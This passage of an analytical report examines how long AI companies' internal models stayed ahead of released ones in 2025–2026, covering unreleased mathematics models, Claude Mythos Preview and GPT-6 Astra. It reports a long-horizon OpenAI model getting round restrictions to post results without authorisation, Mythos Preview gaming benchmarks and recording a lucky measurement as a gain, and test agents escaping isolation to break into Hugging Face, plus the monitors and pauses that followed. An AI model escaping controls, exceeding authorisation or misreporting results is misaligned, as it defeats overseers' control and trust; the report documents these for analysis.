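Meta also delayed its next model, code-named Avocado. It finished pretraining the model by the end of December 2025 and planned to release it in March 2026. Williams, citing the New York Times, writes that Meta postponed the release because the model did worse than rivals' leading models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, apparently the same model. Measured from the end of pretraining, as Redwood Research measured it for GPT-4, the gap before release was more than three months, and Meta knew for at least part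 of that time that it was behind.

Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but missed the date because the model fell short in coding, then reportedly restarted its training, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026). In August, SemiAnalysis reported that Google might have shelved the model and could promote Gemini 4 early in its place, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

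It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is withholding a model because it is disappointing, because it is too expensive to serve, or because of safety concerns, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Companies rarely volunteer that a model was disappointing. When asked about the Behemoth reports, a Meta spokesperson said the company had never released everything it developed, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A company's later actions are more informative. Meta stopped testing Behemoth and started again, and the New York Times learned of both within months. There is no comparable record for Claude 3.5 Opus, so its absence from the market can't count as evidence that Anthropic was secretly ahead.

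## Unreleased mathematics and reasoning models at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders never got to test Behemoth, but since July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly published results from models that customers could not use. Most of these results are in mathematics, where experts can check an answer without access to the model that produced it. They are good evidence that a company's best internal model can be well ahead of its products, but there is much less evidence that staff used these models to build AI.

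### The Olympiad model of July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Contestants write proofs, often several pages long, for six problems over two days. According to Scientific American, AI systems had failed badly at such problems until that year. The model was not the upcoming GPT-5, and it took hours to solve problems, according to the blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

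Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people at leading AI companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. The researcher added that this result was an exception because it came from recently developed techniques and surprised even many colleagues. If those colleagues didn't know how good the model was, few of them could have been using it in their work.

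It is unclear which released model first matched the unreleased model. The 2025 problems and their solutions were soon online, so later models could have seen them in training, and a high score would mean less than the original result did. Customers almost certainly had a better model by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credited it with new results on decades-old open problems, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The gap was therefore probably no more than about fourteen months and may have been far shorter.

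OpenAI had no obvious lead over its main rival, Google, which reached gold-medal level at the same Olympiad with a version of Gemini. In an account quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google mentions extra training on multi-step reasoning, more thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company's approach was a bit different.

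As with o1, the method may have been more useful to OpenAI than the model. Three researchers built the system in a final two-month sprint, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They used general reinforcement learning techniques that also work when answers, such as proofs, are hard to check. Much of AI research also lacks simple answers to check, so the same techniques could in principle help train a better research assistant.

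In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a harder set of ten unpublished problems that eleven mathematicians had taken from their own research (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The company had first claimed six but withdrew one.

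### The long-horizon model and the pause in its use

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among *n* points on a flat surface, could grow only slightly faster than *n*. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

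OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reports that during limited internal use the model repeatedly got round technical restrictions to do things that staff had not authorised, such as posting results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. By 20 July, some staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

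OpenAI doesn't say when the pause started or ended. The GitHub incident happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, so the model was running inside OpenAI by about 11 May. Customers still did not have it on 20 July. The pause probably took up several weeks of that period, so staff could work with the model for less time than had passed since its first use.

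The July disclosure also contains the best evidence that one of these mathematically strong models did useful AI research. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each step changes the network slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. Engineers normally lower the rate towards the end of training so that the network settles. The model devised a new schedule, named PowerCool, that lowers the rate along a power-law curve. OpenAI calls the improvement significant.

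OpenAI's lead on this small discovery ended almost at once, because other contestants saw PowerCool on GitHub before OpenAI closed the submission. Six successive record entries cited the method and brought the number of steps down from 3,030 to 2,890, or by just under 5%, although PowerCool was presumably only one of the ideas behind them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while another company, Prime Intellect, was testing the model.

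The speedrun gives a clear score and takes little compute to repeat, so it suits a model that can keep trying for hours. Few questions in frontier research are as easy to test, and a trick that helps a small network may not help a large one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it has used PowerCool in its own training runs.

Staff also seem to have used the model for everyday work. Some of OpenAI's examples involve a project-tracking tool and employees' remote machines, which suggests ordinary engineering. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote that the company had withdrawn "a well loved system" for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration". If so, staff worked faster with the model than with whatever they used during the pause. The remark gives no idea how much faster, and access to the model was limited throughout.

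### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at an existing model's prices, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The first customers got access to Astra in September.

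A newer model produced the next result, a proposed solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI published it on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a smooth flow can break down within a finite time.

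OpenAI called this model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra and said it had been in training since 28 August, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes*. It therefore can't be the model from May, though both could share an older base. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September, four days into that training. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that work in parallel and exchange messages, reached a solution 88 hours after the first one started. OpenAI was thus getting major results from a checkpoint within days, long before the model was finished.

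The rumours concerned other people's work on famous problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related questions with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says it saw none of their work. Comparing their year with OpenAI's 88 hours would be misleading, because the pair solved a different problem and OpenAI started with a strong hint that progress was possible.

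On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with further results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so they come from the same model or perhaps a later checkpoint of it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy.

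Outside checks of this collection are incomplete. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. Passing the Lean check shows that a theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it has not published the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

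OpenAI says it is working to release the model but has given no date. The model was still unreleased on 24 November, twelve weeks after OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium problems, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). That report covers staff who doubt that such models can ever be released safely.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, if true, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate.

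Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. He said he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026). "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Only he and Anthropic know how the work was divided. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

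Mills describes the model as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. In August, Anthropic had reported a partial result on the same hypothesis from an unreleased model. That model worked alone for about a day and a half, split the task among 60 subagents and tried 650 ideas, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*. The model behind the August result may have been an earlier checkpoint of the one Alpöge used, but this is a guess.

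Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. This one is very probably right. Alpöge released no conventional paper, only some 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, on four grounds:

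1. Lean's standard mathematical library states the hypothesis correctly.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not an easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland also found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumptions added. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, though not the broadest one, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

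The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but that an argument that passes the computer check would very probably satisfy him. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long in ordinary form, too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the computer check as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

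The hypothesis also allows a rare but rough comparison between two companies' unreleased models. OpenAI tried its new model on all the open Millennium problems in September, and its October release contained only partial progress on this one. Anthropic's model succeeded about two months later, working with an expert who had thought about the problem since his student days. The expert may account for much of the difference, so the result is only weak evidence that Anthropic had the better model.

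### Strong models and everyday AI research

Several of the results share a model, and some links remain uncertain.

| Result | Date | Model | Status for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal level | July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model, not GPT-5 | Unclear whether it became a product |
| First Proof problems | February 2026 | Unidentified OpenAI model | Unclear |
| Unit-distance disproof and PowerCool | By May 2026 | OpenAI's long-horizon model | Still unreleased on 20 July 2026 |
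| Ten open problems | August 2026 | Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | Release began in September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts | September and October 2026 | Newer OpenAI model | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 |
| Partial Riemann result | August 2026 | Unreleased Claude | Unclear |
| Riemann proof | November 2026 | "Research" Claude, possibly the same as in August | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 |

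Only the long-horizon model has a public record of doing AI research. There is no good evidence that staff used the Olympiad model, the Navier–Stokes model or the Claude behind the Riemann proof to build AI. Mills cites insiders who list rapid advances in AI research among the abilities of internal models, but their accounts concern what the models can do, not what staff used them for. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, but doesn't say which models wrote the code.

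A model that is excellent at mathematics can still be a poor tool for AI research. A company can test a proof with just a proof checker, but testing a new training method requires a training run, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. An engineer fixing a broken training run also wants an answer in minutes, so the hours the Olympiad model spent thinking would have been a nuisance. OpenAI could hardly have given each engineer 10,000 agents, either. For Navier–Stokes alone, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output, and Brown called the run a "very expensive process", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026).

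By late 2026, cost was a weaker reason to doubt that such models were useful. The ten August solutions cost about $200 each in tokens, and the average October result needed only a few hours of computing that OpenAI already sells. A researcher could give a model a hard question in the evening and read the answer the next morning. Safety restrictions may have been the bigger obstacle. OpenAI ran its Navier–Stokes agents in isolation and under strict monitoring, which works for mathematics but is awkward for research that needs the company's code, data and chips.

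OpenAI also used more than one model for the Navier–Stokes project. After the new model found a proof, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing only days before, spent 17 hours translating and checking it in Lean. OpenAI doesn't explain why it used Astra, but it evidently found the older model good enough for a demanding technical job. For AI research tasks where a released model is also good enough, access to an unreleased one gives staff little advantage over customers.

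## Claude Mythos Preview: from staff use in February 2026 to a public model of its class in June

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of early access. Anthropic published the date its staff first got the model, compared it with the model its customers had, and tried to determine whether AI had sped up the company's research. Mythos Preview also clearly did what Charnock and colleagues call privileged tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with the model in April, reports that the company deployed Mythos Preview in-house first and used it for research, model training, security and safeguards. Staff relied on it heavily for coding and generating data, and often let it work on its own.

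### From first staff use to a public model

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first staff use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 to customers | 19 days before |
| 24 February | Staff get an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review | 0 |
| Late March | A leak reveals the model | About 30 |
| 7 April | Announcement and restricted release | 42 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 | 51 |
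| 9 June | General release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | 105 |
| 12–13 June | The US government restricts access to Fable 5 | 108–109 |

The model stayed secret for about a month. Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public by default, and the company had left that setting on, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included drafts of a blog post about a new class of model, larger and more intelligent than the Opus models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed, called it "a step change", and said that selected customers were already testing it. A few outsiders therefore had access before the announcement, though Anthropic hasn't said from what date.

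In April, Anthropic said it had held the model back mainly because of the model's skill at breaking into software, and added that its own safety policy had not required the decision. But in the leaked drafts, the company also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. Some of the wait may therefore have gone into cutting costs, as it probably did with OpenAI's o3, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

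Mythos Preview never had a general release, so the 105 days end with the release of a newer and slightly better model, which *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same day. Anthropic released that model in two forms with the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. The 105 days are therefore how long Anthropic's customers waited for a model at least as good as the one staff had in February.

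The 105-day count is slightly misleading in two ways. Staff had already used Mythos 5 extensively before 9 June, so for an unknown part of that time they were working with a better model than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 also routes requests on certain subjects, including building frontier language models, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the wait did not end on 9 June for customers doing that work.

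The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to Brevix's *AI / LLM Intelligence Briefing* (2026), an unsigned news digest. For those customers, general release had lasted three or four days. Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.2 on 10 November, as Willison noted that day.

### How much better it was

When staff got Mythos Preview, the best model Anthropic sold was Opus 4.6. The two differed most strikingly in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates two cybersecurity skills, finding a weakness in software and developing a working attack from it. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a rough description of a known weakness and has to reproduce it in real software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 67%. The gap was wider in developing attacks. Opus 4.6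 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test on the same version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could exploit one bug, while Mythos Preview could exploit four and did so far more reliably.

However, skill at breaking into browsers does little to speed up AI research. Anthropic's tests of research engineering are more relevant, and the company ran most of them on all four models.

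| Task | Opus 4.6 (public from February) | Opus 4.7 (public from April) | Mythos Preview (staff from February) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a low-level program run faster | 190× | 371.75× | 399.42× | 430.93× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.78 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 30.75× | 50.67× | 60.81× | 69.61× |
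| Controlling a four-legged robot (score) | 20.96 | 24.73 | 30.87 | 29.54 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.83% | 70.4% | 77.2% | 85.3% |

The figures for training a small language model are Anthropic's corrected ones. In June, the company found that earlier trials had run on different types of processor, so it repeated the test on one type.

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on every task and was about twice as good at speeding up training. By mid-April, customers had Opus 4.7, which closed between about 40% and 90% of the gap, depending on the task. Anthropic's staff had their largest lead over customers on this kind of work for 51 days, and for at least the first part of that time they had only an early version of Mythos Preview.

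The scores also depend on the software around the model. With an experimental set of tools, Opus 4.6 made the low-level program 427 times faster, a larger speedup than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard set. Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways. In the training task, it moved the real computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task, it trained on the answers. Anthropic left those trials out of the results.

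Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine learning problem whose solution nobody had published. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test the same four. They thought the model was a significant step up for real research, but found that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew conclusions too confidently. The problem was also unusually well suited to an AI system because it had a clear score and gave quick feedback.

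Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that nobody had thought so of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspects that the numbers for Mythos Preview would have been lower if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

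### The dispute over the capabilities index

A single score for general capability makes it possible to compare this jump with earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from the analysis of exams, to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model tends to do well on benchmarks below its level and badly on those above it. The shared scale allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic built its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, many of them private, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

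On Anthropic's version, its best models had improved by about 15.5 points a year, along a fairly straight line. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a blog analysis of the jump. Gaining 5.8 points at the old pace would take about four and a half months, so Anthropic had a model of this quality that much earlier than the trend implied.

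The blog analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates. The first uses scores read off Anthropic's graph, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. That difference is roughly six months of normal progress in the two months between their announcements, which agrees well with the 5.8 points. The second estimate, used in the title, comes from one of Anthropic's fitted slopes, which was 4.28 times as steep as before and would mean 8.6 months of progress in two. The lower estimate is more believable because the steep slope depends almost entirely on two models announced two months apart.

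Over such a short period, the choice of date greatly affects the apparent pace of progress. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on the day staff got it, the same jump would have appeared to take 19 days. Measured to 9 June, when customers could first buy a model of this class, progress since Opus 4.6 ran at roughly one and a half to two times the old pace. An index that uses announcement dates therefore reflects both the speed of research and a company's decisions about when to announce its models.

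Others doubt that the jump was so large, or that it matters much. According to the blog analysis, Ramez Naam used Claude to help convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result, although at least one other score in his graph seems to be wrong. Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its private benchmarks than to public ones, which would inflate its own index.

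The blogger Zvi gives a simpler explanation in *Claude Mythos #3*. Mythos Preview is larger than any Opus model, so its size should add to the usual progress over time and put it above the line. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that its training took about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That is close to the industry's long-run trend, but it could still have been a big increase for Anthropic.

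Later models fit this explanation. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out after Mythos Preview, were back on the old trend line. Mythos 5 was above it by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic thus seems to have two parallel trend lines, one for Opus-size models and a higher one for Mythos-size models. The jump was real, but most of it probably came from the model's larger size, not from a faster trend.

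### Anthropic's test for AI-driven progress

Anthropic's safety policy gave it a formal reason to look into the jump. The policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it describes as roughly fitting two years of progress into one. Only a speed-up caused by AI counts, because hiring more people or buying more chips could also make progress faster. The company has to find the cause only if capability is rising faster than before, since otherwise AI can't be causing a large acceleration.

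The test itself is simple:

1. Anthropic takes only those of its models that set a new record on its index.
2. It picks a recent model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. It divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that capability is rising twice as fast.
4. It repeats this with three different breakpoints.

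With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. By this measure, Anthropic's progress had clearly sped up, by far more than a factor of two at the upper end. Anthropic warns that the error bars are large, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this good, and that choosing other reasonable benchmarks would change the result.

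Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. For the steeper slope, Anthropic gives four reasons to think that AI wasn't responsible for a doubling.

Anthropic first traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made these advances without significant help from the models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence and the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because it won't reveal what the advances were, though it gave its external reviewers some more detail.

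Second, staff could not have used Mythos Preview to build Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution to the jump came from earlier models. The jump therefore can't show how much Mythos Preview will contribute to later models.

Anthropic also argues that research does not speed up by the same factor as staff productivity. On average, technical staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI, but testing new ideas still takes computing power, and the company estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two. Its last reason is that closer examination did not support early reports of large contributions by the model.

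Greenblatt calls the argument from timing backward in a footnote to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, Greenblatt argues, we should expect a stronger model to speed it up even more. A steep slope caused by Opus 4.5 and its predecessors would therefore make Mythos Preview more alarming, even though Mythos Preview had not caused the slope. Greenblatt considers this a minor to moderate flaw.

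He is right about the logic. The timing is a good reason not to treat the slope as a measurement of Mythos Preview, but it is no reassurance about what the model will do. However, the objection matters only if AI caused the acceleration, which Anthropic denies based on its interviews. The case therefore depends heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check. The interviews could also miss some of AI's contribution. Researchers can easily remember who had an idea, but they may not notice how many small experiments they ran sooner because a model wrote the code. Mythos Preview's larger size independently supports Anthropic's conclusion, since a company can train a bigger model without help from AI.

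### The research contributions that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major contribution to Anthropic's research. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had carried it out reliably. In others, it was no longer clear who deserved the credit after Anthropic reviewed the full sequence of events.

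Anthropic doesn't describe the contributions or say how many there were. It also points out a bias in its method. It checked only impressive claims, which could turn out to be overstated but were unlikely to be understated, and nobody looked for useful work by the model that people had overlooked. The check is therefore better evidence about first impressions than about the model's total contribution. Staff who have just received a much better model tend to overestimate it, and their early remarks are often all outsiders hear about an unreleased model.

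A model that reliably carries out someone else's plan still makes research faster, even if it contributes no ideas. The early reports were wrong about who had done the thinking, but the time savings could have been real.

One of Anthropic's examples of failure shows how such a claim can arise. A user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After it had finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. The program's typical running time stayed at about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a single run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. In its notes, it described the approach as "same code, lucky measurement". Anyone who read only the record would have wrongly credited the model with a further 1.4% improvement.

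### The first evidence from the next model

By June, Anthropic could look for the effect it could not observe in April. If Mythos Preview had greatly sped up the company's research, the next models should have been further above the trend.

Opus 4.7 came too early to show whether staff access to Mythos Preview sped up research, because Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview and must have done most of the work before staff had the stronger model for long. Mythos 5 is a better test. It scored 161.29 on Anthropic's index, and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.91 after Anthropic recalculated the index with newer data. A gain of 2.4 points in the 63 days between the announcements is about 14 points a year, slightly below the old pace. Anthropic considers this inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next. However, the difference is well within the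 margin of error, so the pace could have been much higher or lower.

METR reached a similar view with different tests. It tried an early copy of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in research and development, and the model generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The improvement seemed roughly in line with the trend. But the tasks were too easy to establish how capable Mythos 5 was, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

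Both results are weak evidence on the value of early access, because so little time had passed. At most 105 days separated the first staff use of Mythos Preview from the release of Mythos 5, and pre-release testing took up some of that time. If Anthropic had started pretraining Mythos 5 before 24 February, Mythos Preview could only have helped with the later stages. The results count against a sudden, very large acceleration, but they would not have revealed a 10% or 20% increase in research speed. Anthropic's unpublished internal measures are consistent with this. The company reports a meaningful speed-up, mostly in engineering work, that is well short of a doubling.

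### The argument of June 2026

In early June, Anthropic wrote on X that its engineers now shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and that its data showed Claude speeding up AI development. It called this a possible path to AI that builds a more capable successor by itself. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup* gathers these posts. The 52 in its headline is probably the score of 51.91 that Anthropic first published for Mythos Preview on the task of training a small language model. That score is for one program in a test and does not measure how fast Anthropic's staff work.

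A few days later, many people in the field were angry with Anthropic over a safeguard in Fable 5. It detects attempts to build frontier language models, for example by setting up pretraining or designing AI chips. In the first version, users could not see when the safeguard was interfering with their work. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter that also reported the anger among developers of open models. Willison wrote of a "huge outcry" and pointed out that Anthropic had put the policy in its system card, where it was easy to miss.

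Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. It apologised and told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June, it had changed the safeguard so that an Opus model answers such requests, and Anthropic's own apps notify users when this happens. Anthropic argues that without the restriction, Fable 5 could speed up other companies' work on powerful AI without their taking comparable precautions. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models, but it says a technical barrier also stops those who would ignore the ban.

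The policy favoured Anthropic's own researchers, who could use the full model to build the next one, while a competitor who paid for Fable 5 could not. Anthropic's posts are poor evidence of whether the model was helping it pull ahead of its rivals. The eightfold increase in code is measured against Anthropic's own past, and nobody published a matching figure for OpenAI or Google. More code also doesn't mean proportionally better models. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to advertise its progress.

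The best available evidence suggests that the effect is modest. Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, and OpenAI had finished pretraining its own next large model, code-named Spud, by late March. A rival with a comparable model loses little when Anthropic restricts Fable 5. The restriction affects university groups and developers of open models more, because they have no equivalent in-house model and must use Opus 4.8 for the same work.

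## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: releases restricted and cancelled over safety

With Fable 5, Anthropic limited what customers could do with its strongest model while its own researchers kept the full version. OpenAI's safety measures in the second half of 2026 also applied to its own staff. The company paused training, stopped some internal use of its newest models and cancelled a release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
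|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra has critical cyber capability, and pauses some work on it |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra has reached that level |
| 3 September | Staged release of GPT-6 Astra begins |
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses frontier training for 11 days |
| 29 September | Press reports that OpenAI has dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, expected in October |
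| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship before Astra, and to "an even more capable pre-release model", as Transformer quoted it. Astra, the next flagship due for release, was an obvious candidate for the pre-release model. If it had been that model, OpenAI would have had Astra running at least 54 days before its release began.

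However, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra was not involved, and it has repeated this since. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model involved as an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several that OpenAI had begun training with reinforcement learning in May and June with no plan to release them. OpenAI is the only source for this, but its account is detailed and consistent, so the 54-day figure should not count as a gap for Astra.

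The research model has no release gap, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. It could still have given staff an advantage, since OpenAI considered it more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI describes it only in training and tests, and the company quarantined its weights after the incident. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then deactivated the model, which ended any help it might have given researchers. OpenAI had also withdrawn its long-horizon model from staff that year, but later restored their access.

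### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in Astra's coding and hacking skills. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the higher of two cybersecurity thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

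- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one expert-led test in which the model built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page.

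The Critical threshold matters for early access because it also limits development. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. They also call for the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

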